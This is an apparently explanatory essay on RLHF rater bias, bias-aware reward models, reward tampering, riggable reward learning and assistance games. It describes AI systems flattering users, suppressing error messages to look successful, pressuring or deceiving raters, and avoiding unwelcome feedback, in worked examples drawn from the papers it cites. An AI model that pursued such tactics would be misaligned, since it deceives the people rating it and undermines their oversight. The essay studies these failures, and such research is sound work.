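# Do Bias-Aware Reward Models Remove the Incentive to Exploit Raters, or Move It?

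## How a reward model learns from raters, and what it means to correct for a bias

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems, mostly language models, for work where no program can check whether an output is good. People, called raters, compare outputs and pick the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on those picks to score outputs nobody has looked at. Finally, they adjust the AI system's policy, the rule by which it chooses outputs, until its outputs score highly.

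Raters make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are systematic. Many people prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them, even when the correction is right. A reward model trained on these preferences rewards agreement, and a policy trained against it drifts towards agreeing. Developers could try to prevent this with a bias-aware reward model. It contains a rater model, which is an assumption about how what a rater values determines their ratings, including their systematic errors. This assumption makes it possible to infer the rater's values from the ratings. In principle, the policy then gains nothing by pandering, but researchers have not settled how far this holds with real raters.

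### From picks to scores

A rater sees a prompt x, say a user's question, together with two outputs y₁ and y₂, and picks one. To turn picks into scores, developers assume that the picks follow a formula. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry or Boltzmann formula, which Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, write with an explicit parameter β for the rater's consistency:

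P(rater picks y₁ over y₂) = σ( β · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the value of an output. At β = 0, the rater chooses at random. At β = 1, the rater chooses an output that is one unit better 73% of the time, and at β = 4, 98% of the time. A rater who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores r that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

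Raters' picks carry information only about differences in score. Adding the same constant to the score of every output for one prompt doesn't change the predicted picks, which is harmless because the policy only chooses among outputs for the same prompt. The picks don't determine the scale of the scores either, since doubling β and halving every score leaves the predicted picks the same.

A Boltzmann-rational rater makes only random errors, and makes more of them when the two outputs are close in value. These errors average out over many comparisons. They are also useful, because a 90% win rate indicates a bigger gap in value than a 60% win rate does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, call this assumption noisy rationality and contrast it with biases that behavioural economists have documented for decades, such as short-sightedness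 and optimism, which push choices in a consistent direction. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct these biases. Checking raters against one another may not help either, because raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias and therefore agree with each other (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

### From scores to a policy

Developers next adjust the policy to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with. The penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It keeps the system from wandering off into strange text that happens to score well. For any reward r this problem has an exact solution:

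π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / τ )

where π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one. So training reweights what the system already produced. If one output scores 0.5 higher than another, training with τ = 1 multiplies its relative odds by about 1.6, and training with τ = 0.1 multiplies them by about 148. A smaller τ means stronger optimisation. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution, but most of the theory in the field starts from it.

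Best-of-N sampling is another way to optimise against a reward model, and it takes less compute. It draws N outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising N has much the same effect as lowering τ.

### Quality and flattery

A small example will serve for most of what follows. Every output has a quality q and an amount of flattery f. On reflection the rater cares only about q, but in the moment judges by q + b·f, where b is the strength of the bias. A naive reward model, fitted with the plain Boltzmann formula, recovers what the picks reflect, namely q + b·f. A bias-aware reward model has an estimate b̂ of the bias and subtracts it:

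inferred reward = q + b·f − b̂·f = q + (b − b̂)·f

The slope on flattery is now b − b̂. If the estimate b̂ is exact, the slope is zero and flattery earns no reward. If b̂ is too small, some of the reward for flattery remains. If b̂ is too large, the reward model punishes flattery, which the rater may not have wanted either.

Suppose b = 0.5 and β = 1, and a rater compares two answers to the same question. The plain answer has q = 2 and f = 0, and the flattering one has q = 1.5 and f = 2. The rater judges them at 2 and 2.5, and so picks the flattering answer 62% of the time. Training against the naive reward with τ = 0.1 multiplies the relative odds of the flattering answer by 148. With b̂ = 0.5, the flattering answer's inferred reward is instead 0.5 lower than the plain one's, and the same training divides those odds by 148. The correction therefore has a large effect on the trained model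 even though the rater's preference is fairly mild.

A policy has an incentive to exploit its raters if it could raise its inferred reward by triggering a rater's error, or by changing the rater, without producing more of what the rater values. This doesn't require intent, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common whatever the reason for the score.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied the real counterpart of this example. Sycophancy, in their usage, is agreement with a user's false belief. They proved that training shifts any behaviour according to its covariance, under the starting policy, with the exponentiated reward. Under weak optimisation the exponential drops out, and in the notation above the change in average flattery is roughly

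(1/τ) · [ Cov(f, q) + b · Var(f) ]

An exact correction removes the second term, which is the exploitation, but leaves the first. If flattering answers are better on average, a policy trained on a perfectly corrected reward will still flatter somewhat more than before, as a by-product of giving better answers. A rise in flattery after training therefore does not prove that the correction failed.

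They also measured how often existing reward models favour agreeing with the user over correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling then made the system more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. This is decent evidence for how reward affects behaviour, but weaker evidence for how raters affect reward, because the experiment used finished reward models and did not go back to the people whose choices trained them.

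### Whose error is it?

A reward model can be wrong in ways its raters never were. The standard example is length, since reward models tend to score longer responses higher. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its research plans, gives two possible explanations. Raters may reward informative answers, which tend to be long, and the reward model may have learned to use length as a proxy for informativeness. Or raters themselves may like long answers, or may fall back on "longer is better" when they are tired or cannot judge the content.

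In the example, the fitted reward is actually q + b·f + e, where e is the error the reward model itself adds. A rater model describes b, so even a perfect one can't help with e, an error no rater made. More varied comparisons could help with e. For example, raters could compare answers that are equally informative and differ only in length. If they split evenly, the reward model's preference for longer answers is part of e. If the raters do have the bias, these comparisons would only measure it more precisely. An evaluation of a correction should separate b from e, which requires more than the finished reward model.

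### Four things people mean by "correcting" a bias

One way to correct for a rater's bias is to model how the bias affects their choices, then use that model to infer their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program that treats choices as noisy but rational will conclude that this person values smoking. The researchers instead modelled hyperbolic discounting, a bias in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is the strength of the bias. A simulated agent sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop, and gives in because the donut looks better from close up. In one test, the agent ended up with donuts two times out of three. A model without the bias inferred that the agent preferred donuts, while the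 researchers' model gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café, which is modest but probably about right for three observations. The program inferred the strength of the bias along with the preferences, but the researchers had to supply the form of the bias.

The same approach works for false beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a case in which a simulated overseer could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. The paper proposes modelling what evaluators believe the AI did and using that model to interpret their feedback, though it acknowledges that nobody can write such a model down exactly.

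**Learning the bias from data.** If researchers cannot list every human bias, a neural network might be able to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their motivating case is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Researchers who assumed the wrong bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues instead trained a network to imitate the person's planning procedure, then solved for the rewards. This requires some extra assumption, so they assumed either that the rewards were known on some tasks or that the person was close to optimal. Learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong bias, but the network was so much less accurate than an exact planner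 that the loss far outweighed the gain. Like those of Evans and colleagues, these experiments used moves on small grids, not ratings of text, so they illustrate the idea more than they show how it would fare in RLHF.

**Subtracting a named feature.** A method much closer to what developers do in practice is to pick a feature that looks suspicious, measure it, and subtract a multiple of it from the score. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a simple classifier on the reward model's internal activations to produce a sycophancy score S, and replaced the reward R with R − λS. They tested it on feedback about 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, using best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the feedback selected by the original reward followed the user's stated opinion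 more closely, while the feedback selected by the new reward followed it less closely.

Horter and colleagues lower β for comparisons that an AI judge flags as probably biased, so those comparisons have less influence on the fitted reward model.

R − λS has the same form as the bias-aware reward in the flattery example, with λ in place of b̂, but the two numbers are chosen differently. An inversion derives b̂ from a claim about how much the rater's picks overstate flattering answers. Papadatos and Freedman set λ so that the penalty would vary about three-quarters as much as the reward did. Shapira and colleagues, who derive a similar penalty, make it just large enough that training does not push agreement with false beliefs above its starting level. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe the general recipe for such subtractions as estimating how strongly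 the reward tracks a feature across a fixed set of outputs, then removing that contribution. None of these numbers is an estimate of the rater's error. If length goes with high scores partly because thorough answers are long, the recipe can also remove some of the reward for thoroughness. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues also warn that "removing a feature from the reward does not remove the pressure to exploit it".

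Down-weighting also falls short because, although Horter and colleagues do want the rater's underlying preferences, they infer them from the ratings that look clean. A lower β describes a noisier rater, but a flattered rater is not noisy. If β is lowered equally for every comparison, the best-fitting reward is still a multiple of q + b·f, and flattery is worth as much quality as before. Inverting a rater model can use the biased rating itself. In the numerical example, a 62% win rate means that the flattering answer leads by 0.5. The rater model attributes 1.0 of that to flattery, so the answer must be 0.5 worse in quality. Only researchers who invert a rater model or learn one from data attempt that step, so only they can claim to recover what a rater values from ratings that the bias has distorted.

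### Triggering an error, or changing the rater

The discussion so far assumes that the rater does not change. The bias b exists before training starts, and the policy exploits it by producing outputs that trigger it. When developers collect all their ratings before training, the policy can exploit raters only in this way, because it cannot change choices they have already made.

Many rounds of rating and training with the same people create another way to exploit them. Suppose early versions of a system flatter a little, the raters get used to it, and b rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A correction that still uses b̂ = 0.5 now leaves a slope of 0.3 on flattery, which the policy's own outputs caused. Re-estimating b each round would fix this, but it would not help if the policy shifted what raters value, so that they became content with work that is easier to produce. In that case q itself has changed,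 and an accurate rater model will recover the new q. The correction methods of Evans and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues in 2019 take the chooser's values as given and have no term for this change.

### A live proposal, and what is in dispute

Researchers have continued to consider inverting a model of human behaviour since the arrival of large language models. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind (Rohin Shah is also first author of the 2019 paper) write that bias is an issue for every method of overseeing AI systems, and they name two remedies: avoid situations where the bias is extreme, or correct for it explicitly by "inverting" such a model. They call learning the relevant biases ambitious and propose it only tentatively, saying that one could seek to model systematic bias and correct for it automatically if it turns out to be a problem in practice. They cite the two older papers but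 present no new experiment, and most of their plan for oversight relies on other techniques, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

How far we can rely on a proposal like this depends on three questions. The first is whether a correct rater model removes the incentive to exploit raters. It does in the flattery example, because b − b̂ = 0, but that example has one bias, one rater and a quality that the picks fully reveal. The second is what happens when the rater model is only nearly right, as every real one will be. Hong and colleagues write that if small errors in the model of the human can cause catastrophic errors in the inferred reward, the whole framework of reward learning looks ill-fated. The third is what counts as a bias, which someone has to decide. The example assumed that flattery is worth nothing to the rater, but a real rater might say that warmth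 is part of what makes a reply good, and the picks would look the same either way.

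## The case that a correct rater model removes the incentive

In the flattery example, the AI system gains nothing from flattery once the estimate of the bias is exact (b̂ = b). The general argument has four premises. First, what the rater values is a fixed fact, which the system can learn about but cannot change. Second, ratings matter only as evidence about that fact. Third, the rater model gives the right probability for every rating, whatever the rater values and whatever the system did to obtain the rating. Fourth, the system pursues what the evidence indicates the rater values, rather than high ratings. If all four hold, the system gains nothing by tricking a rater into a high rating, because a correct rater model already predicts that tricked raters give high ratings.

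Suppose developers think a new kind of answer is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse than the plain answer, and they ask a rater with b = 0.5 and β = 1 to compare the two. Without flattery, the rater picks the new answer 73% of the time if it is better and 27% of the time if it is worse. Adding four units of flattery makes the new answer look two units better than it is, which raises these figures to 95% and 73%. Overall, flattery raises the new answer's chance of winning from 50% to 84%.

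Developers who ignore the bias read every win as a 73% chance that the new answer is better, and every loss as a 27% chance. Flattery raises their estimate from 50% to 66% on average, which creates an incentive to flatter. Developers who know b conclude 57% from a win and only 15% from a loss, since an answer that loses despite the flattery is probably bad. Their estimate averages exactly 50%, where it started. Flattery only makes the comparison less useful to them, because their estimate moves by about 11 percentage points on average, instead of the 23 it would move without flattery.

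### Ratings as evidence about a fixed reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the argument with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something (a reason to influence it as a means to reward) only if a path of arrows runs from one of the agent's actions through that thing to a reward. Such a path exists when a reward function keeps learning from feedback while the agent acts, because the agent's actions affect the feedback, which changes the reward function, which sets the reward. The agent may therefore gain by tampering with the feedback.

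A "direct learning" agent pursues the intended reward itself, which it cannot observe and has to learn about from ratings. Ratings affect the reward only by informing the agent's later decisions, so the only instrumental goal the agent can have for the ratings is to make them more informative about the intended reward.

Their example is a grid where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent's initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. The user corrects it when the agent visits, but the agent can also change it directly by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both. A direct learning agent that trusts the user's correction goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

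Everitt and colleagues give cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), now usually called an assistance game, as an example of direct learning. In CIRL, a person and an AI assistant work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this affects the assistant's behaviour. An assistant tries to install some software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it is not. Logging is off by default. Without logs, the person does best to skip the experiment and get 0. With logs, the person can run it only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. In the best joint strategy, the assistant therefore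 turns logging on, which reveals its own failures. By contrast, earlier work on RLHF cited in the paper found an incentive to hide error messages to get better feedback.

Everitt and colleagues' result depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the ratings are private to the agent, so that they affect the world only through what the agent does after seeing them. This assumption fails if a company also publishes the ratings and wins customers with them. If serving more customers helps the agent achieve its goal, the agent has a reason to inflate its ratings, whatever they reveal about the reward.

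The ratings must also give the agent no information about how the world works, apart from the reward. In practice, what people like helps predict what they will do next, so an agent might seek the ratings that best predict the rater's behaviour, even if other ratings would reveal more about the reward.

Finally, the reward must not depend on the ratings themselves. If raters enjoy giving top marks, or if the designers have defined success as a high average rating, the agent again has a reason to produce high ratings. The agent must also believe that the reward is separate from the ratings. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) point out in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that people might send a large reward to show they are satisfied with something about the world, and an agent might conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. No observation can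 refute that conclusion. They argue that approximate solutions to assistance games can fail in a similar way. Designers therefore have to build in the distinction between a rating and the thing it rates.

### Why the expected conclusion does not depend on the policy

In the flattery calculation, developers who knew b started at 50% and ended at 50% on average. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when this must happen. It studies agents that learn a reward function while acting on it, and defines two properties. Learning is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on which world the agent is in, so the agent's experience can reveal it but not alter it. Learning is unriggable if no policy can change the reward function the agent ends up with on average.

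Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. Write μ for a possible world, h for a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and π for its policy. The probability that the agent ends up assigning to a reward function R is, on average,

Σₕ P(h | π) · [ Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h) ] = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ)

The two sides are equal because beliefs updated by Bayes' rule average out to the beliefs held before the update. The policy π does not appear on the right. The same reasoning applies from any point in the history onwards, so the expected reward function is a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. The agent's actions still affect its score, but they cannot change, on average, the reward function used to score it.

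The running example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever the parent says as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child who adopts it gets a reward of 10, while a child who adopts medicine gets 1. In the first case, the parents are certain to agree, and they are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". Learning is then uninfluenceable, because the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world and the child can learn it by asking either of them.

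Now suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Learning is still unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is no longer uninfluenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact about the world determines which goal is right, and the child sets the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

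Lastly, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can now pick a goal by picking a parent, so learning is riggable. The child will ask the mother even if asking her reduces the reward by 1, because 10 − 1 is still more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by the standard of either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable learning process, some relabelling of the reward functions would produce this kind of waste.

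The child follows the same rule in all three cases, and only their beliefs about the parents change. Similarly, when an AI system treats a rater's verdict as the definition of its goal, how far it can steer its own learning depends on whether raters would disagree and whether it can predict how they would disagree.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid version of the example. Each step took 0.1 off the agent's reward, and an agent that asked nobody stayed undecided and valued each career at half its reward. They compared a standard agent, which adopted the first answer it heard, with an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say.

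| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's standard | Reward of the agent that follows the mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear what it could already predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
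| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who trains on ratings, because the agent avoids feedback that it can predict will be unwelcome. Still, the numbers illustrate the definitions more than they test them, because the researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was correct and built the better-performing agent to follow it.

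Unriggable learning can still leave room for serious manipulation. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess. A coin flip will decide which side it plays, and it will get a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it swaps, there is a one-half chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the learning is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because it is much easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one. Similarly, an AI system that could choose its raters might send its weakest answers to lenient raters and its strongest to strict ones, without changing how lenient raters are on average.

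Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable learning process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards, if we allow enough possible worlds and some strange reward functions. For the child whose parents answer independently, the counterpart's reward in the world where both say "banker" is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which is not what the parents meant. Uninfluenceable learning therefore guarantees that the target stays fixed, even if it is the wrong target.

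### The incentive to find out

Even an agent with the right target and a correct rater model has a reason to seek information. This is usually welcome, since an assistant that is unsure what someone wants should ask. But the theory does not limit the agent to polite questions, and Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user about their preferences.

An assistant can also have reason to deceive a person in order to learn her preferences. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is optimised for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and only a little about the processor's brand. The assistant doesn't know this, and will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her. If both computers on offer are CPU machines, her choice reveals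 only which brand she prefers. The assistant therefore does best to make one look like a GPU machine and see which she picks.

Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, every optimal strategy involves either this kind of interference or a person who communicates by choosing options she doesn't prefer. If the person and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions, an honest optimal strategy always exists. But Emmons and colleagues point out that real communication takes time and effort, and that people and assistants will sometimes misunderstand each other.

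This assistant has no incentive to exploit the person in the sense defined earlier, because its deception helps it give her more of what she values. Many people would still object to the deception. If the inferred reward includes a dislike of being deceived or pressured, the assistant will weigh that dislike against what it could learn. But developers must also infer the dislike correctly, and ratings of finished answers may contain little evidence of how raters want to be treated.

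A correct model of random error can also give an assistant a reason to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues describe a person choosing between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which identifies only the better setting. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because she makes more mistakes when the manual shows her that the stakes are low. Withholding the information is harmless here, but the incentive to do so arises even though the rater model, the most common one in the field, is correct.

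### The rater model must cover manipulated raters

The hardest of the four premises to satisfy is that the rater model has the correct likelihood, meaning that it gives the right probability of every rating. This includes ratings from people whom the system has misled, pressured or worn down, since an exploitative policy would produce such ratings. Everitt and colleagues observe that the usual Boltzmann model does not cover them, because it assumes that raters are noisily rational and a manipulated rater may not be.

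Suppose again that the new answer is either one unit better or one unit worse than the plain one. The system finds a way to pressure raters, without flattery, into picking its answer 99% of the time whatever its quality. If the likelihood includes this effect, a win is equally probable in both cases, so the estimated chance that the new answer is better stays at 50%. If the likelihood covers only flattery, a win raises that estimate to 73%, and because the answer nearly always wins, the average estimate is also about 73%. The policy then still has an incentive to exploit its raters, even if b̂ is exactly right.

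The martingale argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns averages under the agent's own beliefs. An agent whose likelihood accounts only for flattery does not expect pressure to change its win rate, so it has no plan to deceive anyone. When answers that pressure the rater win more often, the agent concludes that they are better and produces more of them. Everitt and colleagues' result still holds for this agent, which values ratings only for their information but mistakes manipulated ratings for information.

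The agent also cannot learn the right likelihood from data within the model, because it never observes the intended reward. If raters approve more often under pressure, either the answers are better or approval is weaker evidence of quality, and the ratings fit both explanations. The designer must therefore supply the likelihood. Shah and colleagues faced the same obstacle in their 2019 experiments, so they needed extra assumptions about the rewards or the person. Developers could also plant answers of known quality, but this only helps with the kinds of manipulation they have thought to test.

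Stuart Armstrong, first author of the 2020 paper, develops a related objection to CIRL in a blog post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. He thinks CIRL wrongly assumes that people know their own values and are rational, or irrational only in a specific, noisy way. Suppose an assistant can manipulate a person with trickery, drugs or propaganda, and knows that the person will pursue one goal if it does and another if it doesn't. What should it conclude the person wants?

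The assistant could treat the person as partly irrational and look for the true goal behind their behaviour. But many combinations of goal and irrationality fit the same behaviour, so the assistant needs a further assumption to choose between them. The natural assumption is that a goal produced by manipulation doesn't count. Armstrong replies that if the assistant could recognise all its manipulative actions, there would have been no problem in the first place.

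Alternatively, the assistant could assume the person has a single compound goal, which is to get one thing if manipulated and another if not. Formally, the assistant would then be learning a fixed fact rather than choosing the person's goal. In practice, it would manipulate the person whenever the resulting goal was easier to satisfy, much as the chess agent swaps its rewards.

A commenter on the post considered these failings minor, because nobody can expect an AI to work out what people want if they are irrational or can't work it out themselves. That may be a fair defence of CIRL as a general framework, but it is less convincing for bias-aware reward models, which exist to deal with people's irrationality. Armstrong's objection leaves the original argument valid, but makes its requirement of a correct rater model very demanding. To write such a model, designers must already have decided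 which influences on a rater count as manipulation, including influences that no system has yet tried.

### Asking what the rater would have said

Armstrong et al. and Everitt et al. both discuss a way to avoid specifying the likelihood. Armstrong et al. illustrate it with an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If someone wrote the reward an hour ago, the agent cannot influence it. If the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. But suppose the reward is what someone would have written in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but has no reason to, because tampering would not help it learn what the person would have written.

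In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, designers choose a safe policy that should have little influence on the user. The agent learns from experience how users update its reward function, predicts what that function would have become under the safe policy, and maximises the predicted function. Nobody has to specify how ratings relate to true values, as long as the user's reactions follow stable causal patterns that the agent can learn and that hold in both the actual and the hypothetical case.

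This approach has several drawbacks. The predictions can take a lot of computation, and the agent still has an incentive to seek information. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. This seems a serious problem for RLHF, where developers often want raters to react to faults that appear only after training. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking someone a question.

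In the flattery example, even a rater whom the system has never influenced judges by q + b·f. The counterfactual reward therefore removes the incentive to change the rater but keeps the incentive to trigger an error the rater already had. Developers could subtract b̂·f from this reward, but that would still require a rater model. That model would be easier to get right because it would only need to describe raters in the conditions that the safe policy creates.

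### From planning agents to trained policies

Most of these results concern ideal agents that plan ahead and learn about their reward while acting. In the simplest form of RLHF, developers freeze the reward model before they train the policy. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to such offline training in some form, but leave the details to future work.

The closest agent in their analysis evaluates every plan with its current reward function and ignores the possibility that the function will change. It has no instrumental goal of influencing later versions of the function, provided that the function scores only states of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, another of Armstrong's posts, gives an example of the problem this avoids. All of a robot's possible reward functions give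 a higher reward for asking before acting than for acting without asking. If the robot gives someone heroin without asking, it will see their ecstasy and learn that the reward is 5 for doing so and 7 for asking first. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will learn that these rewards are −1 and 1. Asking is better under both reward functions, but the robot gives the heroin without asking because 5 is more than 1. The commenter proposed that the robot choose each action using its current estimate of the reward and update only afterwards, as in early work on learning from human preferences.

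Freezing the reward model removes the incentive to change raters within a round of training, even without a rater model. But a frozen naive reward model still gives flattery its full reward. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases, analyzing tampering with the reward process but not the gaming of a badly specified reward function.

For a frozen reward model, the case for bias correction rests mainly on the algebra of the flattery example and needs no theorem about planning. If the correction is exact for every output the policy could produce, and if q can be fully recovered from the ratings, then the inferred reward equals q and the policy gains nothing by exploiting raters. Later sections examine both conditions.

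A frozen reward also gives up the incentive that direct learning agents have to stay uncertain about what the user wants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, note that RLHF does not encourage this uncertainty, which discourages the system from asking clarifying questions. They argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward rather than on feedback. To test whether such games are practical, they trained assistants to help people build houses in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

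The right incentives were not enough to produce a helpful assistant. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built essentially none of the house, and about 7% of it after extensive adjustments. The researchers think PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates the two tasks. Its assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158. In a study with real people, participants rated a version of this assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness and a human expert 4.0.

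This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a larger scale, but it shows little about manipulation, since the assistants could only move around and place or break blocks. The researchers also chose the simulated people's goals, so they could compute the true reward during training. For language models, they suggest that one model could play a person with a written task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then be rewarded for fooling the judge but not the simulated person.

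Removing an incentive also doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour. Under the KL-penalised solution from the previous section, two outputs with equal inferred reward keep the relative odds they had before training. If a starting policy often flatters, and flattery makes its answers neither better nor worse, then after training with an exact correction it will flatter as often as before. Getting rid of the flattery requires a reward that favours something else. *MONA* (2025) presents a training method intended to reduce reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers did not intend) and tests it on a policy that always hacked its reward in a simulated environment. Trained with this method, which does not reinforce the hacking, the policy unlearned the hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a policy trained from scratch.

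## What even a correct rater model leaves undetermined

The argument for bias correction assumes that developers can fully recover quality from the ratings. They can in the flattery example, because flattery shifts a rater's judgement by a known amount, which developers can subtract. But if a rater can't tell a good outcome from a bad one, both get the same rating. Developers may know exactly why the rater can't tell the two apart and still not know which one the rater would prefer if they could.

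One source of this problem, studied in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), is that raters often see only part of what an AI system did. A chatbot's user doesn't see the web pages the chatbot read, and a software assistant's user may see only a log. Raters form beliefs about the rest, and those beliefs can be wrong.

### Looking good and being good

In their model, the policy sees everything, while the rater sees only an observation o, such as a log. Call a complete sequence of events a run, and let G(s) be what run s is really worth to the rater. After seeing o, the rater gives each possible run a probability B(s | o), and judges the log by its expected worth:

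(BG)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s)

The rater then chooses between two logs by the usual Boltzmann formula, with these expected values as the scores. Lang and colleagues consider this model optimistic about human raters, who make other mistakes too.

A naive reward model, fitted as if raters saw everything, gives each run the value that its log appears to have. The overestimation error of a run is how much better it looks than it is, and the underestimation error is how much worse it looks. Averaged over the runs a policy produces,

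apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, which here is the truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has more overestimation than the reference and looks better. It shows *overjustification* if it has less underestimation than the reference but is truly worse. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly meeting going through last week's work. The advisor ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

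They prove that if naive training produces a policy that isn't truly best, and the best policy doesn't look best, the trained policy must show at least one of these failures. This assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The proof follows from the equation above. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than the best policy's. That requires more overestimation or less underestimation than under the best policy. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or how much true value is lost, and naive training can still find the best policy when that policy also looks best.

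### Two installation tasks

In the first of their two main examples, an agent sets up a user's computer. It installs graphics drivers, which are worth 1, and can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics processors. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case the log still shows a successful installation but has no trace of a failed one. The user dislikes hidden failures a little more than open ones, so suppose a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5.

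If a log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 for an open failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an open attempt is worth 3.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. An attempt with errors suppressed is worth only 3 on average, but the rater values it at 4.5, so naive training selects it, which is an example of deceptive inflation. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than five-sixths sure that a log showing only the drivers means a hidden failure.

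Suspicion can also lead training astray. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a total of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values this at −4.4. The same rater correctly values an open attempt at −2.5, so naive training selects overjustification: the agent makes an attempt that usually fails but proves that it hid nothing. With a more trusting rater, the agent would hide its failures instead. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below one-third, no level of suspicion leads naive training to the best policy.

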